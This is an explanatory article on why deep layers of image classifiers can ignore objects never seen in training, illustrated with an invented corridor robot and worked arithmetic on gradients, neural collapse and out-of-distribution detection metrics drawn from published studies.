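# Why deep layers of an image classifier can ignore objects never seen in training, and how to detect it

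## What the failure is, and the terms needed to follow it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one label from a fixed list. A convolutional neural network does this with a stack of layers. Each layer computes its values from the layer below, and the top layer gives each label a score. The network learns from pictures whose labels are known. When a new picture contains a kind of object that was in none of those pictures, the layers near the picture can respond to the object while the layers near the output hardly do, so the network picks a label as if the object were absent.

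Suppose a small wheeled robot drives itself along office corridors. Its camera feeds a classifier with three labels, "left", "straight" and "right", and the robot moves accordingly. Engineers trained the classifier on thousands of corridor pictures, all with clear floors. Then somebody leaves a cardboard box in the middle of a corridor. The classifier outputs "straight" with a probability of 0.99, the same as at that spot the day before, and the robot drives into the box. Someone watching only the three output probabilities could not tell the two days apart.

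The robot and its numbers are invented, but similar machines exist. Kim and Chen (2015), in *Deep Neural Network for Real-Time Autonomous Indoor Navigation*, steered an indoor drone with a convolutional classifier that imitates a pilot's choice of command. The survey *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) describes another drone whose network picks left, right or straight, though that network trained partly on recorded crashes and so had seen obstacles. Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks*, built a drone that follows forest trails with a network called TrailNet, which classifies the view as facing left, centre or right. They handled obstacles separately, with a module that estimated depth to catch things no training image had covered and an object detector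 that looked for people and animals. The corridor robot has no depth module or object detector.

Developers often have only clear scenes to train on. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) points out that pictures of obstacles on railway lines hardly exist and are hard to make safely, and that nobody can list in advance everything that might end up on a track. An *unfamiliar object* is one of a kind that appears nowhere in the training pictures. It is an *obstacle* when it lies where the system is about to move.

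### From pixels to a label

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Suppose a 3×3 filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 0 over plain floor of brightness 120, because the products cancel. The sum is 3 × (180 − 120) = 180 where that floor meets the left side of a box of brightness 180. The edge of a door frame with the same contrast would also give 180. The filter can't distinguish a familiar edge from an unfamiliar one, which is why the first layers respond to the box.

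The sums from one filter, arranged by position, form a *feature map*. The layer sets negative values to zero. Some layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, shrinking the map and discarding exact positions. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined an eight-layer network of this type, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters of 7×7 pixels and, after pooling, outputs 96 maps of 55×55 values. The second layer's filters slide over that stack of maps instead of the picture, and later filters slide over the maps from the layer before them. Layers near the picture are called *shallow*, and those near the output are called *deep*.

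Each value in a feature map depends on a limited patch of the picture, its *receptive field*, and the patch grows with depth. PilotNet makes a good worked case. It is a network that outputs steering angles for a car, described by Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*. Its first three layers have filters 5 pixels wide that move in steps of two; its last two convolutional layers have filters 3 wide that move in steps of one. The rule is:

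new width = old width + (filter width − 1) × spacing

where the spacing is the distance, in picture pixels, between neighbouring values in the layer below.

| PilotNet layer | Calculation | Receptive field (pixels wide) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 4 × 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 + 4 × 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 + 4 × 4 | 29 |
| 4 | 29 + 2 × 8 | 45 |
| 5 | 45 + 2 × 8 | 61 |

A first-layer value can cover a bit of the box's edge, while a fifth-layer value can cover the whole box and some of the floor around it, if the box is far enough away. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) runs the same arithmetic backwards to trace a feature to the region of the picture that produced it. These widths are upper limits. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a pixel's influence falls off roughly like a bell curve from the centre of the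 field, and only a fraction of the field matters in practice. A box at the edge of a deep value's field may therefore have very little effect on that value.

After the last convolutional layer, the network usually joins its maps into one long list (9,216 numbers in the network of Zeiler and Fergus) and passes it through a few layers in which every value can influence every value of the next. The last list before the scores holds the *final features*. For each label, the network multiplies the final features by that label's own weights and adds up the products to get the label's *logit*. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the clear corridor gives logits of 1.0 for "left", 6.0 for "straight" and 0.5 for "right", the powers are about 2.7, 403.4 and 1.6, and "straight" gets a probability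 of 403.4 / 407.8, or 0.989. If the box shifts the logits to 1.1, 5.9 and 0.6, "straight" gets 0.987.

Training sets the weights. For each example, the engineers' software computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. The loss is 0.011 for a probability of 0.989 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The software works out how the loss would change with each weight, moves all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many small batches of pictures. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so if every training corridor is clear, having no response to boxes does not increase the network's loss.

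It also means that a probability of 0.99 is weak evidence. The first version of TrailNet gave its winning class between 0.9 and 0.99, and the drone kept turning too late because the output so strongly favoured flying straight. Smolyanskiy and colleagues attributed this to overfitting and changed the loss to reward less extreme probabilities. The final network scored 84% on a standard set of trail pictures, against 92% for a rival, but it was the only one that flew a 250-metre test trail without a human taking over.

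### Edges first, objects later

Establishing what the layers respond to is harder than establishing how they compute. The usual account goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who found the nine strongest responses of a given feature map across a set of photographs. For each response, they set everything else in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to pixels. The result showed which structure in the photograph had activated the map. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 responded to parts that belong to particular classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects in varying poses.

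The order does not always hold. In the all-convolutional network of *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), edge-like filters appear only in the third layer. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) also objects that people interpret such images mostly by eye. But Zeiler and Fergus also ran a test that does not rely on visual judgment. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer in turn to sort a different photograph collection, Caltech-256. Accuracy was 24.6% from the first layer, 46.0% from the third and 71.7% from the seventh, so deeper layers did carry more of what separates one kind of object from another.

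That result suggests that deep layers can be useful beyond the training labels, since they helped with a new collection of photographs. But that network had learned from 1,000 kinds of thing in all sorts of settings, while the corridor robot's network learned three labels in a single building. A reasonable guess is that the robot network's deep layers respond to whatever distinguishes a left turn from a right one, such as the line where floor meets wall, and barely respond to a box.

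Deep layers also discard information in normal operation. When Zeiler and Fergus slightly shifted or enlarged a photograph, the first layer's values changed dramatically and the top layer's changed much less. This is desirable because a dog moved slightly to the left is still a dog. It becomes a problem when the layers discard information about the box in the same way.

### Measuring an alarm

If the label gives no warning, detecting the unfamiliar object requires another signal. *Anomaly detection* is the task of flagging inputs that depart from some idea of normal. In *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) give a never-before-seen object in a normally clear corridor as one example of an anomaly. They build their detectors from normal pictures alone, because anomalies are rare and a collection of them would not be representative.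 The detector gives each picture an *anomaly score*, meant to be higher the less the picture resembles the training data. Much of the literature on classifiers instead uses the term *out-of-distribution* (OOD) for inputs of a kind that the training data did not cover.

Two numbers sum up how good such a score is. Say the robot's engineers score ten frames:

- clear corridor: 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60
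- corridor with a box: 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The box frame at 0.25 scores higher than three clear frames, those at 0.40 and 0.55 score higher than four each, and the other two score higher than all five. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.84. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An alarm that returns the same score for every frame also gets 0.5, which is the expected result if the box doesn't change the values the alarm uses.

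*FPR@95*, a more practical measure, is the share of anomalies accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal frames. (The "false positive" in the name is an anomaly that passes for normal.) With only five clear frames, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to be 0.60. Three of the five box frames fall below it, so FPR@95 is 60%. This alarm would miss most of the boxes despite its AUROC of 0.84. Much of the poor result is due to one odd clear frame. If it had scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, AUROC would be 0.92 and FPR@95 would be 20%.

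Even the 95% is a lenient standard for a working system. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would set off an average of 1.5 false alarms a second in an empty corridor, unless the system combines frames before it reacts.

In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021) report real AUROC values for a corridor dataset. They drove a small ground robot through the service floor of a university building and trained a detector on 25,844 normal frames. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a picture through a narrow layer and rebuilds it, and the rebuilding error is the score. It has no steering classifier, so its results cannot show what a classifier's layers lose. On whole frames, shrunk to 64×64 pixels, its AUROC was 0.74 over all eight kinds of anomaly. An average like this can hide a complete failure on small objects. The AUROC was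 1.00 for tilted or dirty cameras, 0.85 for floor mats and 0.67 for people, but 0.48 for screws on the ground, slightly worse than guessing.

### Misnaming, unread doubt, and loss

A robot that hits a box may have gone wrong in any of three ways, and they need different repairs.

The network may *misname* the object. In an example from *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), a system that labels every region of a street scene marked an animal as a person. The check meant to catch unexpected objects also missed the animal, but the system still had an obstacle on its map. The corridor robot doesn't label objects, so its nearest equivalent would be to treat the box as an end wall and output "left", which might still prevent a collision.

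The object may instead raise the network's *uncertainty* without anything downstream using it. Suppose the box lowers "straight" from 0.99 to 0.60 and raises the other two labels to 0.20 each. A robot that follows the most probable label still goes straight. Using all the probabilities may not help either. TrailNet's controller computes its turning angle by subtracting the "left" probability from the "right" and multiplying by 10 degrees, so an equal rise in both gives 10 × (0.20 − 0.20) = 0, and the robot doesn't turn. Because the probabilities do show the uncertainty in this case, an engineer can add a rule that stops the robot when confidence falls below some level.

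In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) warn that common ways of estimating a network's uncertainty may be inaccurate on inputs very different from the training data. Their robot used an autoencoder to check each image for novelty and switched to a cautious default behaviour when an image appeared novel.

In the remaining case, *loss*, the output shows no sign of uncertainty. The edges of the box appear in the shallow feature maps but fade in the deeper layers, so the final features are almost the same as for a clear corridor. The logits barely change, and no threshold on the output probabilities can reliably separate the two scenes. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) traces this kind of loss to training on *single-domain data*, pictures that all share one visual setting, as the robot's corridors do. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar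 and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers trained this way can have an FPR@95 above 50% even when the new pictures come from an entirely different setting. They also found that unfamiliar pictures usually leave a small trace in the final features, in directions that the class scores hardly use. Those experiments replaced the whole picture, whereas a box changes only part of an otherwise ordinary one, so its trace could well be fainter.

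A network does not always lose an unfamiliar object. Bojarski and colleagues mapped which parts of the road picture most influenced PilotNet's steering, and the map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as they knew, had never been in the training data. In another picture, the map left out a line of a pedestrian crossing. PilotNet was trained on roads full of other vehicles, which probably helped with the construction vehicle, while the corridor robot's training included nothing similar to a box. Whether a given network loses a given object can be measured by running the same scene with and without the object and comparing the two runs layer by layer.

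## Why training removes the response to objects it never shows

The simplest classifier that could steer the corridor robot is a linear model, in which each label's logit is a weighted sum of the input features. Let one of those features, x, be 1 when a box is on the floor and 0 when the floor is clear. Training moves the weight on x according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. For the cross-entropy loss and the label "straight", that is

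gradient = (p − t) × x

where p is the probability the model gives "straight", and t is 1 if "straight" is correct and 0 otherwise. Every training corridor is clear, so x is 0 in every example. The gradient is therefore 0 too, however wrong the model is about the picture.

Weight decay, a common setting, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Without it, this weight keeps its random initial value. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, the weight is 0.99995^100,000, or about 0.7%, of its initial value.

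A real box would change many features at once. Suppose it switches on 2,500 features whose untrained weights are random, with a typical size of 0.02. Their contributions to the "straight" logit partly cancel, so the sum is typically about √2,500 × 0.02 = 1. If that lowers the logit from 6.0 to 5.0, the probability of "straight" falls from 0.989 to 0.972. A different random start could just as well have raised the probability. After 100,000 steps with weight decay, the typical shift in the logit is 0.007, and the probability stays at 0.989.

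*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) described a more general version of this, in which very large networks have a "frozen subspace" of weights where gradient descent learns nothing. In linear networks, according to *Minnorm training* (2018), the frozen directions are those at right angles to all the training examples. These include single features like x and any combination of inputs that comes to zero in every training picture. Under plain gradient descent, the initial weights in these directions never changed, and they made the network worse on new data.

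Something similar happens in networks with nonlinear layers. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found a large set of directions in weight space along which training barely changed the weights. The set depended much more on the structure of the input pictures than on their labels, and it nearly disappeared when the pictures were white noise. The experiments used small networks and datasets.

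The zero-gradient argument applies to things absent from training, not to a constant background. The corridor's grey floor appears in every picture, so its feature is a constant such as 1 and its weight does get a gradient. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) analyses networks in which one input stays fixed throughout training. In a linear case, the weights on that input get the same gradient as the bias (the constant a layer adds to its sums), so the difference between them never changes. The floor therefore acts as a second bias, and the network's response to a red floor would depend on how the total constant happened to split between the floor's weight and the original bias.

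### Why the edge filters survive

The first layer of the robot's network responds to boxes, although the linear argument alone implies that every layer should ignore them. This happens because a convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, and its gradient sums the contributions from all positions. Every door frame and wall corner in the training pictures contributes to the gradient of the vertical-edge filter. Training keeps this filter because walls help to separate "left" from "right", and the filter then also responds to the side of a box.

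Deeper layers combine edges into more specific patterns, and the response to the box starts to weaken there. A filter in a middle layer might respond to a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. Some corners of the box match an arrangement that also occurs at door frames, but others match nothing in the training pictures, so training has built no filter for them.

The linear argument applies fully if the network has a fully connected layer with separate weights for each position of each map. If no training picture of a clear corridor has a vertical edge in the middle of the floor, the vertical-edge map is always 0 there, and the weights for that position get no gradient. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, instead averages each of its last maps into a single number. The edges of a box then contribute to the same averages as the edges of the walls, and a small box changes those averages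 only slightly.

Ordinary classifiers show a comparable loss with depth. *Prune and distill* (2022) tracked simple visual information through VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Information about corners peaked in the fifth convolutional layer and then declined, and information about the orientation of edges declined faster. To separate the effect of training from that of depth, the researchers also built hybrids with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. These showed that training removed information about brightness and contrast from the deeper layers.

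Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had more control over which properties were relevant. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks to name one property while ignoring the others. They then trained a linear decoder, a simple classifier, to predict a property from a layer's activations. Decoding accuracy for the ignored properties was lower than in an untrained network but still above chance. In AlexNet, an eight-layer network, accuracy also fell from layer to layer before any training, so the architecture accounts for part of the loss.

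When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet favoured colour. Shape became harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training, even though it was still useful for predicting the label. A network trained on corridor images could similarly learn to recognise turns from the ceiling lights and make little use of anything on the floor.

Those ignored properties varied from picture to picture, so a network that let them affect its scores would have made mistakes, which training would reduce by suppressing the response to them. A box that never appears in training causes no mistakes there. The network's response to it can still fade through weight decay, or because the box resembles clutter that training did suppress, such as shadows and stains on the floor. Hermann and Lampinen's result therefore supports the idea of partial suppression but doesn't test it on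 an object that was entirely absent from training.

The number of labels may matter too. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) divides a deep network into early layers that make the classes separable and a "tunnel" of later layers that compress the result. It tested each layer by training a linear classifier on the layer's output to recognise ten unfamiliar categories of small photographs. Accuracy fell through the tunnel, along with the rank of the features (the number of independent directions they span). Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, so a robot with only three labels may be especially prone to this loss. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) names a form of neural collapse, explained below, as the likely cause, but leaves open whether all networks have such a tunnel.

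### The information-bottleneck argument

*Domain Feature Collapse* aims to prove that this kind of loss is inevitable for single-domain data. Its proof uses two quantities from information theory, both measured in bits. The entropy H(z) is the average amount of information needed to specify z. The mutual information I(x; z) is how much knowing x reduces that amount on average, and it is 0 when x and z are independent.

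Let x be the picture, y its label and z the network's internal representation. The information-bottleneck loss is

L = I(x; z) − β × I(z; y)

where β is a constant. A low loss means that z holds little information about the picture but a lot about the label. The theorem splits the picture into domain features, which identify it as, say, an X-ray, and class features, which determine the label. It assumes that the two are independent and that z depends only on the picture. It also requires z to be *sufficient*, meaning that z keeps everything the picture can tell about the label. Under those conditions, every representation that minimises L has zero mutual information with the domain features.

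The robot's three labels illustrate the proof. If they are equally common, the label has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Every sufficient representation has I(z; y) = 1.58, so the second term of the loss is the same for all of them. Because z depends only on the picture, I(x; z) equals H(z), and the best representation is the one with the least entropy, 1.58 bits, which is just enough to record the label. If z also recorded an irrelevant yes-or-no fact that was true half the time, such as whether the left-hand lights were on, H(z) would rise to 2.58 bits. The loss would then rise by 1 bit without z holding any more information about the label.

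It is doubtful how far this applies to real training. Engineers normally minimise cross-entropy, which contains no penalty on I(x; z). *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that a network may not reach the minimal representation if it has more weights than it needs and is trained without regularisation (penalties such as weight decay). Hermann and Lampinen point out that researchers also disagree about how generally deep networks discard irrelevant information.

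More basically, the theorem does not cover the box. Mutual information is an average over a distribution of pictures, here the training set. Let b be 1 when a box is present and 0 otherwise. In training b is always 0, so it has zero entropy, and its mutual information with z is 0 whatever the network does. The proof excludes variables with zero entropy. Suppose one network ignores boxes, and a second is the same except for an extra final feature that jumps to 10 whenever a box appears. On the training corridors this feature is always 0, so both networks have the same entropy, the same information about the label and the same loss, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other. The reason to expect the network that ignores boxes is the zero gradient and weight decay of the linear model.

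The theory says more about unfamiliar pictures when it turns to partial loss, for which it uses a result called Fano's inequality. Suppose half the pictures come from the familiar domain and half from elsewhere, and a detector must tell which is which using only z. If its error rate is e, then

H(e) ≥ 1 − I

where H(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e, and I is the information z carries about which half the picture came from. With I = 0.1 bits, the detector must be wrong at least 32% of the time. Good detection therefore proves that the information is present. Poor detection doesn't prove that it is missing, because the detector may simply fail to use it. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges this, and also that its experiments never measure the mutual information directly.

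In one of those experiments, a detector failed to use information that the network's features contained. A ResNet-50 trained on microscope pictures of colon tissue was tested with photographs of textures. This group's experiments swap the usual roles in FPR@95, so it is the share of normal pictures flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. Guessing gives 95% under either definition. FPR@95 was 96.1% when the score was the highest softmax probability, but 17.8% when the score was the distance to the nearest training pictures in the same network's feature space. The softmax score did well on chest X-rays, at 3.3%. Both the 17.8% and the 3.3% would be hard to explain if the network had lost all its domain information.

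### Measuring how few directions remain

Yang and colleagues restated the argument in terms of geometry, which engineers can measure on a trained network. They begin with the covariance of the final features, a matrix that describes how the features vary together across pictures. It splits into two parts:

total covariance = between-class covariance + within-class covariance

The between-class part describes how far apart the classes' average features are, and the within-class part describes the scatter around each average. The robot has three class averages, and three points always lie in a plane, so its between-class part has at most two directions, or C − 1 for C classes. If training removes nearly all the scatter within classes, nearly all the remaining variation lies in those few directions, even in a network with 2,048 final features.

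This is the *class subspace*. Yang and colleagues compute it as the directions along which the final features vary most, taking about C − 1 of them. To measure how concentrated the variation is, they use the *effective rank*:

effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. Two directions with half the variance each give an effective rank of exactly 2. Shares of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.2, so the two weak directions barely count.

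The extreme case is *neural collapse*, which can develop when training continues after the network already classifies every training picture correctly. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, set out its four properties:

- The final features of each class converge on their average.
- The class averages end up equally far from the overall average and at equal angles to each other.
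- Each label's weights point in the same direction as its class average, measured from the overall average.
- The network picks the label whose class average is nearest.

For the robot, the averages would form an equilateral triangle, and every "straight" corridor would map to almost the same point. The collapse is complete only after long training, but the tendency appears early.

Suppose a box shifts the final features by 0.1 in a direction outside the class subspace, where clear corridors vary by only 0.01. If clear corridors are typically 1.0 from their nearest training picture within the class subspace, the box increases the Euclidean distance to only √(1.0² + 0.1²) = 1.005. An alarm based on that distance would miss the box because the increase is too small.

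The Mahalanobis distance should do better, because it divides the shift in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction. The box causes a shift of 0.1, which is ten standard deviations, so it adds 10² = 100 to the squared distance. But software often adds a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by almost zero. With a constant of 0.01, the same shift adds only 0.1² / (0.01² + 0.01), or about 1.

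The class scores are even less sensitive. The gradient for a label's weights in the final layer is (p − t) times the final features, so training can only move those weights in directions that the training features use. In other directions, the weights get almost no gradient and decay towards zero, as in the linear model. A shift outside the class subspace therefore hardly changes the logits, so a score computed from them can't recover it.

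Yang and colleagues prove upper limits on how much both types of score can differ between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. The limits are tight only if the unfamiliar pictures look similar to the training pictures within the class subspace and have little *energy* (squared length) outside it. The proofs assume both conditions. The reason to expect the second comes from a separate linear example, in which a penalty on large weights leads the best model to keep only the direction that separates the classes, so any change at right angles to that direction has almost no effect on the features. This example fits the zero-gradient argument, but it doesn't establish how small the response is in a deep network.

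### Eight datasets, two of which do not collapse

Yang and colleagues measured the geometry on eight single-domain datasets. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and held back some classes of each dataset for testing. The within-class share is the fraction of total variance that lies within classes.

| Dataset | Content | Training classes | Training pictures | Effective rank | Within-class share |
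|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | tissue under a microscope | 6 | 46,650 | 5.2 | 0.009 |
| Food | photographs of dishes | 67 | 50,250 | 65.3 | 0.020 |
| Fashion | catalogue pictures of clothes | 7 | 31,500 | 6.2 | 0.028 |
| EuroSAT | satellite pictures of land | 7 | 14,625 | 8.1 | 0.065 |
| Tissue | kidney tissue under a microscope | 5 | 108,060 | 5.3 | 0.072 |
| Yoga | photographs of poses | 4 | 2,307 | 4.5 | 0.651 |
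| Garbage | photographs of waste | 6 | 2,310 | 79.0 | 0.772 |
| Rock | photographs of rock samples | 5 | 1,245 | 307.9 | 0.895 |

In six of the eight, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, although 2,048 directions are possible. Yoga is unusual because most of its variation is within classes but still falls along very few directions. Rock and Garbage did not collapse. According to Yang and colleagues, this is because pictures in the same class, such as one kind of rock, differ so much that the network can't remove the variation without losing information it needs for the label.

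The amount of training could also explain why three of the datasets have a high within-class share. They are the three smallest, and every network made 300 passes through its data in batches of 256, which comes to about 1,500 training steps for Rock and about 127,000 for Tissue. Some of Rock's 308 directions may therefore be left over from ImageNet. Under either explanation, a network trained for a long time on thousands of similar corridors would probably end up closer to Colon than to Rock.

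Keeping more directions also did not make detection easy. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, which used the same type of network, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR@95 of 61.8% for Rock and 13.2% for Colon on unfamiliar pictures from other domains. Rock's classifier was only 67% accurate, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, effective rank alone is a poor guide to how well a detector will recognise unfamiliar pictures.

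Tracking a single network during training gives better evidence that training causes the loss. Yang and colleagues took DINOv2, which had already learned from a broad range of images, and trained it further on single-domain data. As training continued, its effective rank fell and its FPR@95 tended to rise. To limit this loss, they propose a training method that uses an unmodified DINOv2 as a teacher. *Domain Feature Collapse* instead uses an unmodified DINOv2 as a separate filter.

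Across five different choices of held-back classes per dataset, the average energy outside the class subspace was usually higher for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones. This was true in 28 of the 30 splits on the six collapsed datasets and in all ten on Rock and Garbage. If training had erased the response, the difference should not be this consistent, so *attenuation* is a better description. These are averages over many pictures, so they don't guarantee that a detector could pick out any particular unfamiliar one.

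### Collapsed training features can still help detection

If neural collapse were the cause of missed objects, networks with more collapse should be worse at detecting them. The evidence is mixed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that CenterLoss, an extra loss term that pulls each class's features towards their average, made detection worse. But *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) found that stronger collapse went with better detection. It compared two layers of a small network trained on 100 ImageNet categories. The more collapsed layer had an average detection error of 83% on eight unfamiliar datasets, against 91% for the other, though both results are poor. The more collapsed layer was worse for learning new categories, with an error of 64% against 53%.

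Liu and Qin built a detector based on the geometry of collapse. They tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. The features of the CIFAR-10 pictures clustered around their labels' weight vectors, while those of the house numbers lay farther from the weight vectors and closer to the origin. After 50 passes through the training data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for softmax confidence.

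Tight clusters make an outlier easier to detect, provided that the outlier falls outside them. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain many kinds of things in many settings, so networks trained on them probably keep features that respond to a new object, but a network trained on images of one corridor may not.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *feature collapse* for a network that maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. This differs from neural collapse, in which the features of training pictures from the same class converge. In the paper's example, a network learns to separate two clusters of points in a plane and squeezes the whole plane onto a line. A point from an empty region then lands on one of the clusters, so no measure of distance between the features can identify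 it as unfamiliar.

The same happened with images when Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two versions of deep kernel learning, a method that estimates uncertainty from distances between a network's features. Although both versions were about 94% accurate on CIFAR-10, one had an AUROC of 0.876 in telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers, and the other had 0.498, which is no better than guessing. Part of the cause is specific to deep kernel learning, whose loss has a term that rewards features that line up. The robot's cross-entropy loss has no such term.

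Both theories of single-domain training define the domain as a property of the whole picture. Putting a box in a corridor leaves the camera, lights and walls the same, so applying either theory to the box is an inference. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the box may be a harder case than those the theories were developed to explain. With the Mahalanobis score, their average FPR@95 was 26% for pictures from other domains and 70% for held-back classes from the same domain. The zero-gradient argument applies more directly, because it covers any feature that stays at zero throughout training, however small the object that would activate it.

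## What an unfamiliar object does to the final features and the class score

A network with no filters for boxes can still give an unusual score to a picture of a box if the box hides things the network does respond to. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that the best simple methods for detecting unfamiliar objects work mostly this way. These methods use the *max logit*, the highest of the class logits, and treat a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar object. Dietterich and Guyer hypothesize that the max logit falls mainly because familiar features are missing from the picture, not because the network has detected new ones.

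Each logit is a weighted sum of the final features, so it is high when many features with positive weights are active. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of those features, so the sum is smaller.

Dietterich and Guyer first checked this by counting how many final features exceeded a threshold. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. At a threshold of 1, pictures from the known classes had about 10 such features, and pictures from the novel classes had about 6. The known classes had more at every threshold except the lowest. This may not hold for every network. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues point out that some researchers have found larger final features for unknown pictures and others have found smaller ones.

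### Which features lower the score

A count doesn't show whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object from the PASCAL photographs, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. PASCAL marks the outline of each object, so they could blur an object heavily and leave its background sharp. Any final feature that changed must have depended at least partly on the object.

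A *presence* feature falls when the object is blurry, and an *absence* feature rises. Either can have a positive or negative weight for the class, so there are four types. The table gives the effect of each type in image 838, the novel picture with the lowest max logit. The last column shows how much each type lowered the logit relative to its average contribution in known pictures.

| Feature type | When the object is blurry | Weight for the class | Drop in the logit |
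|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | falls | positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | rises | negative | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | rises | positive | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | falls | negative | 0.130 |

In image 838, positive presence features, which normally support the label, account for 83% of the total drop of 7.526. This image is an extreme case, but the same type of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in the score across 857 novel pictures. In the novel pictures with the highest max logits, these features contributed more than in an average known picture. Those objects presumably shared features with a known class, and a max-logit alarm would have missed them.

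The experiment's four types include only features that changed when the researchers blurred known objects. A feature that responded only to novel objects would belong to none of them, so the totals can't rule out such features. The zero-gradient argument is a separate reason to expect that they have little influence on the logits.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **Hiding a known object should make it score like a novel one.** AUROC for telling known from novel PASCAL pictures was 0.67, and it fell to 0.54 when the known objects were blurry.
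- **Training on more classes should help.** Adding 80 classes to a network that had to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes raised its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.
- **The max logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance**, which doesn't consider which features matter to which class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.883 for the max logit and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance.

The last result is the weakest support, because the Mahalanobis distance could fail for other reasons and does much better on some other datasets.

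Later work mostly agrees with the hypothesis but doesn't test it very hard. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed a further prediction, that small deliberate changes to a picture can easily raise its max logit. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) found that a system trained on handwritten digits detected random noise more easily than characters from other alphabets, and cited this as support. But noise has both fewer familiar strokes and more unfamiliar structure than a foreign character, so either difference could explain the result.

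### A new object in a familiar scene

In the PASCAL and CIFAR experiments, the novel object was the subject of the picture, unlike a box on a corridor floor. Dietterich and Guyer expect an alarm based on the max logit to fail when a picture contains both a familiar object and a novel one, because the familiar object keeps the max logit high. They did not test this.

For the corridor robot, the familiar object is the corridor itself. Applying the hypothesis to it gives a prediction, not a measured result. If a box fills the whole picture, it hides the walls and door frames, and the features they activate disappear. The logits drop and the alarm should go off. If the same box stands three metres ahead, the walls still supply nearly all the features that support "straight", so the max logit barely moves, and the alarm would work best only when the robot is about to hit the box.

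The closest measurements come from Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with 70% of each kind shown in its usual surroundings. They tested it on land and water scenes without any of these birds, using a score computed from the logits. FPR@95 was 74% for those scenes and averaged 37% for images from unrelated datasets. The network labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird". Even when the background in training did not predict the kind of bird, FPR@95 was 60% for the birdless scenes and 19% for the unrelated images.

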